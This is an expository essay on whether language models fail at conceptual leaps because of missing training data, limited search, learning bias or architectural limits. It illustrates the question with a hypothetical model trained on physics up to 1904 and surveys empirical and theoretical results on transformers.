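# Why it is hard to tell whether a model's failure to make a conceptual leap comes from missing training data or a deeper limit

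## The question and four possible explanations

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output) until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The resulting model can solve many problems that are not in that text, but it can also fail on a problem whose answer needs an idea the text does not contain. Researchers disagree about what such a failure means. Some think the model lacked information that better text would have supplied. Others think the way these systems learn or compute prevents them from reaching certain ideas, however much text they receive.

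Each explanation calls for different work. More or better data would help a model that lacks data, but money spent on data would be wasted if the network's design is at fault. High scores on hard problems don't show which explanation is right. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) point out that, as far as they know, the models with gold-medal results in competition mathematics had trained on a lot of mathematics of similar kind and difficulty.

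### Terms

The training distribution is the range of examples, with their frequencies, from which a model's training data come. Statisticians call a test out of distribution whenever its examples come from a different distribution, P(test) ≠ P(train). An unusual name in a familiar question is enough to meet this condition. Here, the term covers only tasks that differ from the training data in a way that matters for solving them.

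One-step generalisation is success on a task that differs from the training data by one new combination or one small change to a known rule. For example, a model that has learned to add and subtract generalises by one step when it solves a sum that mixes the two in a new order. A conceptual leap is reaching an answer that requires a concept or assumption not stated in the training data. Inductive bias is whatever leads a model to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. It can come from the network's design, the training procedure or the way the data are encoded.

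### A model of the physics of 1904

Suppose that a laboratory trains a model on everything in print up to the end of 1904, and that the model learns the physics of the day well. It can describe the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, and found none. It can also write down the equations by which the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz accounted for results of this kind. In modern notation, one of them is

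t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for an observer at rest in the ether, v is the speed of a second observer, and c is the speed of light. Two events with the same t but different x have different values of t′. Lorentz called t′ "local time" and considered it a mathematical aid, with t as the true time. In 1905 Albert Einstein treated t′ as the real time for the moving observer. Two observers can then disagree about whether events in different places happened at the same time without either being mistaken.

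An examiner asks the model for the simplest account of why no experiment detects motion through the ether. The model has all the equations, but it explains the results with contracting bodies and local time. Its explanation still assumes absolute time, a single true time for everyone.

### Four explanations of the failure

According to the data explanation, the model fails because its training data was inadequate. The corpus may lack facts, for instance if nobody digitised Lorentz's later papers. It may contain the facts but too few examples of the reasoning, such as cases in which a scientist resolves a contradiction by dropping an assumption that everyone shared. Or there may be too little data overall. Print from before 1905 is scarce compared with the modern web, and a model trained on it may reason poorly about everything.

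An experiment on English grammar shows that a shortage of the right examples can be a separate problem from a shortage of text. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a small model of 124 million weights on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They picked nine grammatical patterns on which it scored below chance at preferring the correct sentence of a pair. On one pattern, which concerns "ever" after "only", training the same network on a hundred times more ordinary web text raised its accuracy from 20.9% to 57.8%. On another, which concerns the noun that a word like "himself" can refer to, the extra text did not help, and Llama-3 70B, a far larger model trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scores only 49.6%. Yet about 30 sentences of the right kind, inside synthetic documents that replaced 0.01% of the small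 model's corpus, raised its accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%.

Accuracy rose on eight of the nine patterns when 1% of the corpus was replaced, though two of those eight stayed below chance. The same amount of random synthetic text did not produce a comparable gain. The ninth pattern did not improve at any dose, and Renduchintala and Bhatia do not know why.

The search explanation is that the model can produce the answer, but only with more attempts, time or tools than it was given. If one reply in ten thousand from the 1904 model abandons absolute time, an examiner who reads ten replies will almost certainly miss it, while one who reads ten thousand has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Researchers express such results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The model may also need a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before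 its answer, or a better harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and number of attempts.

On the learning-bias explanation, the model could represent the right rule, but training leads it to a different rule that also fits the data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Position*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the models openings such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule, and checked whether the models would still make the counts match. The models did so 43.7% of the time. Two other models, one given helpful extra training on such openings and the other harmful, behaved very differently from this and from each other,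 although all three reached the same minimal error on ordinary test strings. Because broken openings never occur in the original data, all three behaviours fit those data equally well, and inductive bias determines which one a model learns from them.

A physics example is closer to the 1904 case. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its output. They found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, whereas a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's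 law every time. The transformer had learned some way to continue orbits that did not use the law of gravity.

The same could apply even more strongly to the 1904 model. It is trained to predict the prose of 1904 accurately, and nearly everyone who wrote that prose took absolute time for granted. Keeping absolute time therefore scores better in training than abandoning it.

The architecture explanation is that no setting of the model's weights would let it solve problems of this kind across many cases under the conditions of the test. The claim has to cover a class of problems because some setting of the weights would produce any single answer, even Einstein's paper word for word. It also has to specify the test conditions because a model can fail under some conditions and succeed under others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model that has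 learned in training who a celebrity's parent is cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models easily reverse the relation when the facts are in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stored the fact, not from an inability to reverse it.

Authors often infer a deep limit when a failure persists despite more training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, argues that errors which survive massive data point to "deeper computational and statistical origins". The grammar study is a counterexample to this inference, though it doesn't refute every conclusion drawn this way. A large model still had the failure after training on 15 trillion tokens, but a few dozen sentences mostly removed it in a small model. Nobody has shown that so few sentences would work in the large model. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning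 Failures*, class some failures as "fundamental", meaning intrinsic to the architecture. But they attribute one of these, human-like cognitive biases, to three causes: biased training text, an architectural feature that favours some orderings of information, and later training on the judgements of biased human raters.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen when someone changes one condition and keeps the rest fixed.

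| Explanation | Add data | Allow more attempts or time | Change the training method, same data | Change the architecture, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: missing facts | Success once the facts are in | Only lucky guesses | No change | No change |
| Data: missing examples of the reasoning | Success with a few apt examples; little from bulk text | Little change | Some gain if the method learns more from rare examples | Some gain, for the same reason |
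| Data: too little overall | Steady gains from ordinary text | Little change | Some gain if the method uses data better | Some gain, for the same reason |
| Search | Not necessary, though it may make the answer more frequent | Success | Success if the method makes the rare answer common | May change how often the answer appears |
| Learning bias | Success only if the new data conflict with the wrong rule | Mostly the same wrong rule again | Success if the new method favours the right rule | Success if the new design favours the right rule |
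| Architecture | No success at any quantity | No success, unless the extra steps or tools enlarge what the system can compute | No success | Success if the new design can express the solution |

The easiest experiment with the 1904 model would be to spend an afternoon running extra attempts. A correct reply, if nobody had hinted at it, would be strong evidence for the search explanation. A hundred thousand wrong replies would show much less. Every other explanation in the table predicts little or no gain from extra attempts, so the failures wouldn't distinguish between them, and a correct reply might still appear with more attempts.

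The last column is the easiest to misread. When a new architecture succeeds on the same data, the old one may still have been able to do the task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed why when they returned to the orbit problem in *From Kepler to Newton*. They fed the network continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made its predictions stable. Then they varied the number of past positions it could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the geometry of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

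Narrowing the window removed the information needed to fit an ellipse. It gave the network no new ability, since a network that receives 100 positions could in principle ignore 98 of them. The change in architecture therefore corrected a learning bias. Fitting an ellipse also suited the training objective, because the networks with long windows predicted future positions more accurately.

### Why the interventions are rarely clean

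The natural way to test the data explanation is to add data, but the data that would fix the failure may also give away the answer. Adding Einstein's 1905 paper to the 1904 model's training data would fix the failure but prove nothing about its cause. Adding a philosopher's attack on absolute time from the 1880s would be a fairer test, but that text also supplies part of the answer. Many texts fall between these two, and there is no rule for separating missing background from the answer.

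The experiment by Zeng and colleagues has the same difficulty on a small scale. They trained small transformers on sums with the digits one to nine and tested them on sums with zero. None succeeded. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums contained zero, a model already trained on English text got more than 60% of the zero problems right. This shows that the network can learn to calculate with zero. But those 64 sums were examples of how zero behaves, so we cannot tell whether the model could have worked this out with some other kind of help.

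The answer, or hints of it, can also enter the training data or the test procedure by accident, which is called leakage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which is public, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in one programming test and for about 76% of the problems in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they confirmed. For the 1904 model, deleting every page that mentions Einstein would therefore not be enough if a misdated textbook explains moving clocks without naming him.

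The columns of the table also overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues added noise to the inputs, which counts as a change of training method but also shows the network inputs that the original data lacked. In a simplified version of the orbit problem, they measured how well a network learns which position labels stand for neighbouring places. Their fitted formula implies that either more data or a different encoding would reduce the remaining error, by about 14-fold with ten times more data and about 21-fold with a tenth as many labels.

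Comparing a model with a larger or newer one is an even less reliable way to tell missing data from a deeper limit, because so much differs between them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles, each based on a simple concept such as "above and below" or "same and different". Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.48%, while Qwen3-32B, an older model with more weights, solved 10.50%. Size cannot explain that gap, but a new generation can bring new data, new training and a new design all at once. The puzzles have also been public since 2023, so leakage into the training data may have contributed. Models did worse on concepts that require comparing objects with each other. The paper suggests that the representation these concepts need may be more complex and also less common in training data, and the scores fit both explanations.

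A model's success can be as hard to explain as its failure. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examined a model that its developers had reported to be "perfectly systematic", meaning that it applied the rules of small artificial languages to new combinations of words. Slight changes to the distribution of its training data produced models that plainly failed to do this.

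Outsiders cannot run these comparisons on the most capable systems, because the training data are not public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data were among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports results. So when such a model makes or misses a conceptual leap, nobody outside the company can check whether the idea was in its training data.

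### Why a step and a leap are hard to tell apart

A conceptual leap should lie further from the training data than a single step does, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that distance. It is even unclear where to measure from, because *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that a model's training distribution becomes ambiguous when training has several phases, such as general web text followed by worked instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that for language models the scoring rule is part of the test distribution. For example, an examiner who accepts "local time" as an answer gives the 1904 model a different task from one who requires it to abandon the ether, even if both ask the same question.

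One common substitute for distance is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁)).

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to estimate how well a model's training data represent a text, because the data themselves are usually unavailable and a model should give low probability to what they represent poorly. Using an open model with published training data, the paper found that perplexity does track how often short word sequences occur in training. But this result concerns wording, not ideas. "A moving clock runs slow" can have low perplexity because its words are common, even if the idea is new to the model, and a familiar theorem can have high perplexity if it is written in odd notation.

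Using another network to measure similarity of meaning works little better. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the texts nearest to a set of story-based reasoning puzzles by this measure, excluding any that posed an equivalent problem, and the model's score barely changed. Training on disguised equivalents of half the puzzles, which were also close to the test by this measure, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves.

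Small artificial settings give more control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts from simple children's stories that contain essentially no spelling mistakes and adds mistakes at a chosen rate, so the distance from the training data is known. But this distance is measured in typing errors, and nobody has an equivalent scale for concepts.

The network's difficulty in the zero experiment may have had little to do with zero's conceptual novelty, even though humanity took many centuries to accept zero as a number. When Zeng and colleagues left out each of the other digits in turn, nine proved about as hard as zero, and the digits in the middle were easier. In base eight, the hard digits were zero and seven. One hypothesis they consider is that the network interpolates between neighbouring digits but cannot extrapolate past either end of the row. If so, zero was hard because of its place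 in the row.

A leap may also be a chain of single steps, as the history of relativity suggests. In 1892 Lorentz proposed that bodies contract along their direction of motion through the ether. By 1895 he had introduced local time, in the approximate form t′ = t − vx/c², and in 1899 and 1904 he extended the equations to higher speeds. In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré raised the possibility that simultaneity is not absolute. He interpreted local time as the time moving clocks show if their owners set them by exchanging light signals and assume that light travels equally fast both ways. He also held that the laws of physics should look the same to every observer in uniform motion. Yet both men kept the ether and still distinguished true time from apparent time. Einstein derived the equations without the ether, from two postulates: the principle of relativity and a speed of light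 that does not depend on the motion of its source. Scholars still disagree about how to divide the credit.

The last move seems like a leap from the physics of 1890, but only like the removal of one assumption once Lorentz's equations and Poincaré's clocks are in place. The 1904 model may not face a leap at all on a strict reading of the definition, because its training text already contains the suggestion that simultaneity is relative.

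This history also bears on an older argument against conceptual leaps of any kind. Zeng and colleagues recall that the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children move from weaker to stronger systems of concepts, and that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this impossible, because learners cannot form a hypothesis that their present concepts cannot express. Poincaré could express the relativity of simultaneity in the vocabulary of 1900, but no one had yet built on it.

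A model can fail to complete a chain of this kind even if it is capable of every step. Suppose that ten independent steps separate a body of text from a discovery, that the model gets each one right half of the time, and that nothing checks its work along the way. It then completes the chain about once in a thousand attempts. To an observer this looks like a deeper limit, although the search explanation is the true one. The choice of cut-off date therefore affects what a failure can mean in work with vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date. A model with a cut-off in 1890 has many more places to go wrong on the way to relativity than one with a cut-off in 1904.

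## What theory says transformers can compute and learn

The architecture explanation is a claim about every setting of a network's weights. An experiment examines only the settings that training produced, but a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every setting. Computer scientists have proved several claims of this kind about transformers. They have also found rules that a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights but is very unlikely to learn through training, which is a form of the learning-bias explanation.

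### The transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions. For position i, it computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, V is a matrix of weights, and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant position j is to position i. The result is a weighted average over positions, and in a language model it includes only position i and those before it. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. The model appends this token to the text and runs again.

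Within one run, each layer processes all positions at the same time, so the number of layers limits how many operations can happen in sequence, however long the text is.

### Answering without intermediate steps

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that, in a single run, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which is enough to record a position in the text.

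TC⁰ is a class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a certain kind of circuit of logic gates. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the input length n, but the circuit's depth, the longest path from input to output, must stay fixed. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes NOT, AND, OR or "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The version in the theorem also requires that a single procedure using very little memory can produce the circuit for each n. To prove such bounds, researchers replace every operation in every layer with a small circuit and connect these circuits. A fixed number of layers then gives a circuit of fixed depth. The circuit needs majority gates to compute attention, which averages over many positions.

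Such circuits are good at counting, but they seem unable to carry out long calculations in which each step depends on the one before. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, the problems out of reach include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether an arbitrary grammar generates a sentence. These results assume that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. Nearly everyone believes this, but nobody has proved it, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

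The bound also concerns exact solutions for all sufficiently large inputs, so a transformer might still solve every instance that fits on a page. These classes can have little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. For example, real models use a fixed number of bits per number, typically 16 or 32, and transformers with fixed precision fall into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Taken literally, this means that no real transformer can decide for every n whether most of n bits are ones, but one could still do so for every text that anybody will give it.

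Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale has similar limits. They also suggest, without evidence, that these limits could help learning by ruling out some wrong rules.

### What intermediate steps add

The bound stops applying once a model can read its own earlier output, because every token it writes adds another run through the layers. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved in one step. To read the tape, the transformer uses attention to add up the past moves, which gives the current position, and then to retrieve the latest token that records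 a write there. A calculation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens.

The table follows the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. Some rows assume an idealised form of attention.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Precision | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None | About log n bits | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About log n bits | Only problems in TC⁰ |
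| About n | About log n bits | Everything a Turing machine solves in about n steps, and nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Any polynomial in n | About log n bits | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | About log n bits | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a slightly larger allowance of tokens helps with some problems. If CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with on the order of r(n) intermediate tokens, then

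CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for every ε > 0 and every reasonable r(n) ≥ n. The symbol ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. Unlike the limits on immediate answers, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

Longer reasoning also makes it harder to tell the architecture explanation from the search explanation. Suppose a model fails a problem with a thousand tokens of reasoning and solves it with a hundred thousand. There may be no setting of the weights that could solve problems of that kind with a thousand tokens, or the model might have been able to find the short solution but rarely did. Repeating the short attempt many times would help only in the second case.

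A polynomial number of tokens can also be more than a real system allows. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes about n² steps to find a path through a network of one-way links. For a description of 1,000 tokens, this could mean a million intermediate tokens, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example of a real limit on text length. Another way to add sequential steps is to send the vectors through the same layers repeatedly without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such "looped" transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought does in the same number of iterations.

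### Composing two facts in one layer

Many impossibility results apply only to unrealistically long inputs. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot recognise parity, for example whether a sentence contains an even number of negations, but other researchers then found transformers that do so reliably for practical purposes. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) looked for a limit that appears at smaller sizes and in a more ordinary task.

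In their task, a prompt lists the mothers of n people ("the mother of John is Helen") and then the professions of n people ("Helen is a doctor"). It ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. If g gives a person's mother and f a person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)). Consider a single attention layer with H heads, which are separate attention calculations running side by side. Each head outputs d numbers with p bits of precision. Peng and colleagues proved that the layer cannot solve the task reliably if

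H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The proof counts the information that reaches the position where the answer must appear. In each head, the sentences about professions contribute d numbers to the weighted sum and one number to the total that attention divides it by. With H heads and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. There are nⁿ possible functions from n people to n professions, so a full table of professions takes n log₂ n bits. The layer compresses this table in the same operation that finds John's mother, so the compression cannot favour her profession over the others. If H(d + 1)p is R bits less than n log₂ n, the layer gets at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of the answers wrong, on average over all functions and questions.

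With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A table of 1,000 people needs about 9,966 bits, so the theorem does not apply. A table of 10,000 needs about 132,877 bits, so the layer must get at least 30% of the answers wrong. The theorem starts to apply at about 1,220 people. It does not guarantee success on smaller tables, and the minimum error it guarantees on larger ones is always less than one third.

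This is an unusually clear case of a failure caused by architecture. The prompt contains every necessary fact, so missing facts cannot be the cause, and neither further training nor repeated attempts would make the layer reliable. But the result applies to one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for several. A second layer could in principle look up the profession after the first has found the mother. A model can also avoid the difficulty by writing "John's mother is Helen" before it answers.

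The problem returns in a weaker form when more functions must be composed. Peng and colleagues showed that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) intermediate tokens to apply functions many times in succession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to L layers by treating each attention layer as one round of messages, and shows that a suitably long sequence of compositions is hard for an L-layer transformer.

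### Rules that a transformer can express but may not learn

The theorems so far concern whether any setting of the weights can solve a problem. A model also has to reach such a setting by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if no setting can solve a problem, no training method can teach the network to solve it, but that even when a working setting exists, training may never find it.

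Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, tried to characterise the rules that training will miss. They define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number k of input tokens that reveals something about the answer. In symbols, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂ₓ; Y) = n^(−O(1)).

X[S] is the content of those positions, P̂ₓ is how often each token occurs in the whole input, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side means this information may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n.

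Their main example is a puzzle about loops. The input is a shuffled list of links between 2n points, which form either one loop through all the points or two separate loops of n points each. The model has to decide whether two marked points are in the same loop. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so combining fewer than n links gives results no better than chance, and gradient descent has no partial success to build on.

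Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million weights. The amount of training needed rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed when n was 7 or more, even though the puzzle has only 14 points at n = 7. It had trained for 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each, about 51 million in total, so the failure is unlikely to come from too few examples of the puzzle.

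Abbe and colleagues also proved, for a variant with three loops, that gradient descent fails to do even slightly better than chance. The theorem assumes that training starts from random weights and that the network and the training time grow no faster than a polynomial in n. It covers very deep transformers, and they note that a transformer whose depth grows polynomially can compute the answer. They conjecture more generally that a transformer can efficiently begin to learn a task exactly when the task's globality degree stays constant.

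Letting the model write intermediate tokens is not enough to overcome the barrier if training only rewards the final answer. Training it on intermediate steps helps, provided each step depends on only a few tokens. With one such format, models that had learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers. With another, models that had learned to add numbers of up to 4 digits could add 26-digit numbers.

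So a learning bias can have the same remedy as missing data. A model trained on millions of questions and answers fails to learn the loop puzzle, but the same model could learn it from worked solutions. Nobody can write those solutions in advance for a discovery that hasn't been made. But a language model facing a new problem has already learned from a great deal of text in which people reason step by step. The theorem does not cover models that start with this training instead of random weights.

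A model's success also needs checking. On a looser version of the puzzle, with 24 links placed at random among 24 points, a transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests by Abbe and colleagues suggested that it was mostly predicting the answer from how many links each marked point had.

### When more context favours the wrong rule

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model learns a shortcut like this when it could express the right rule. They compared two ways of evaluating nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10. A chain-of-thought model works in one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, such as double(2), and passes back only the answer. Both used the same six-layer transformer.

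The chain-of-thought model can express everything the recursive one can. Yang and colleagues proved that it needs only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights to imitate the recursive rule. In their theory, the learner picks the shortest rule that fits the training data, with length measured in bits. If the true rule f* has length |f*| and there are m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned rule has an error of at most

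(|f*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

on new examples from the same distribution. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.7%. The guarantee does not extend to examples from elsewhere. There, a shorter rule that happened to fit the training data can give entirely different answers.

The experiments followed this pattern. The researchers trained both models on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

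| Length of calculation, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model correct | Chain-of-thought model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

In a further test, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut by making a value from deep inside each calculation equal the final answer throughout training. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought model was right only 7.0% of the time and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not read that value when it produced the answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Five other planted shortcuts gave similar results.

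This is strong evidence for a learning bias in these small models, because the right rule was available and the errors matched a specific wrong one. It also means that giving a model more context can make a wrong rule easier to learn. But the researchers could hide the irrelevant context because they knew in advance what it was, whereas nobody in 1904 knew that absolute time was the assumption to ignore. The proof that isolation helps also covers only subproblems that appeared in training, possibly as part of a different calculation. It is therefore about new combinations of familiar parts, which is closer to one-step generalisation than to a conceptual leap.

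### A failure specific to neural networks?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. On this view, neural networks usually only fit the data, which is not enough for such generalisation, however close the fit.

Their simplest case is a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear formula, f(x) = Wᵢx + bᵢ, in each region i. With one input variable, its graph is a chain of straight line segments. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 hidden units to reproduce x². As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of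 usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better.

The network's output continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. Suppose it is learning x² from training data that stop at x = 3, and its last piece matches the height and slope of x² there. At x = 10 the network outputs 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 instead of 100. Training data from larger x would push the start of the error further out, but no finite amount would remove the error. The same network can learn a straight line correctly at any distance, because its structure matches the target.

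The other failure is that a network that represents each person by a vector learned for that person cannot apply a rule about all people to someone for whom it has no vector. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, which build unfamiliar names out of familiar tokens and can read a description of a new person in the prompt. Rocha and colleagues themselves argue that an output inherits the limits only of the fitted components that contribute to it, so not every system with such a component inherits its limits.

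Rocha and colleagues say that every known repair works because a person built the right structure into the network. They add that symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules, also depend on people for their structure, although critics often treat this as a weakness of symbolic systems alone. A symbolic program searching for the physics of 1905 could also stop too early or lack a crucial measurement. So the claim about exactness, if correct, would give neural networks an additional way to fail, but it would not identify the cause of a particular failure.

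They found that, on a synthetic wave pattern, a model that had recovered the exact rule could identify the 56.3% of distant questions whose answers the training data determined. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same questions. A system that could identify when its training data don't determine an answer would provide direct evidence that a failure came from missing data, but it would first have to find the exact rule.

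### From a theorem to a leap

The impossibility theorems above concern formal problems with endlessly many instances, such as loops or tables of any size, rather than scientific discoveries. Einstein's answer is a single text. To show that an architecture rules out the leap to it, someone would have to define the class of problems the leap belongs to and then prove that the architecture cannot solve that class. That is difficult when researchers disagree about what counts as a leap.

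The mathematics of special relativity is a poor candidate for a deeper limit. Deriving Lorentz's equations from Einstein's two postulates takes a few pages of algebra, well within the reach of a model that writes out its steps. Choosing the postulates is harder. Suppose the physics of 1904 rested on 20 separate assumptions and the discovery consisted of dropping the right subset. Testing all 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, would be slow, but none of the theorems in this section rules it out. With 100 assumptions, neither a transformer nor a physicist could feasibly try every subset.

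This picture assumes that the right idea can be stated by deleting something from a list, but some discoveries seem to need a concept that isn't on the list. Even then, the theorems on chain of thought make it hard to blame the architecture, because a transformer that can imitate a Turing machine can calculate with any concept that a computer program can define. If it never arrives at the concept, the cause is more likely to be its training, its data or the length of its search.

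Letting a model write more intermediate tokens, run code or store notes changes the system that a theorem must cover. The TC⁰ bound applies to a transformer that answers at once, and implies little about one that first reasons for thousands of tokens. The results on learning are a more serious obstacle for such a system, though researchers have established them only for small networks and artificial tasks. Anyone who still attributes the failure to the architecture has to identify a step in discovery that it cannot perform, as proponents of the argument from abduction, or inference to a new explanatory hypothesis, try to do.

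## The argument that discovery needs a kind of inference language models lack

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) states this argument most directly. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a current language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist gets from sense experience to axioms, the unproved assumptions of a theory, by an intuitive jump. The scientist then deduces consequences from the axioms and compares them with experience. Zahavy's case against language models has five steps:

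1. Inference is induction, deduction or abduction.
2. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory.
3. Deduction could not have produced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.
4. Einstein therefore reached them by abduction, and he did so by imagining physical experiences.
5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make the jump.

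### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy takes his definitions from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and explains them in terms of a computer program. The rule is the program, the case is its input and the result is its output. The examples in the table come from astronomy.

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Calculating a planet's path from Newton's law and its present position |
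| Induction | Cases and results | Rule | Kepler's laws, from records of where the planets were |
| Abduction | Rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule, that explains the result | An unseen planet, from Newton's law and an unexpected shift in an orbit |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The definition of abduction covers two very different achievements, inferring an unseen planet while keeping Newton's law and replacing that law, as Einstein did. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a press account of the paper, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent an explanation nobody has yet put into words.

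It is uncertain how well models manage even the easier kind. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) write in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* that models' capacity for abduction "remains poorly understood".

### Little error to learn from

Newton's theory was extremely accurate. It treats the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on as equal, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun advances about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so the discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet covers. Astronomers attributed it to a hidden planet they called Vulcan.

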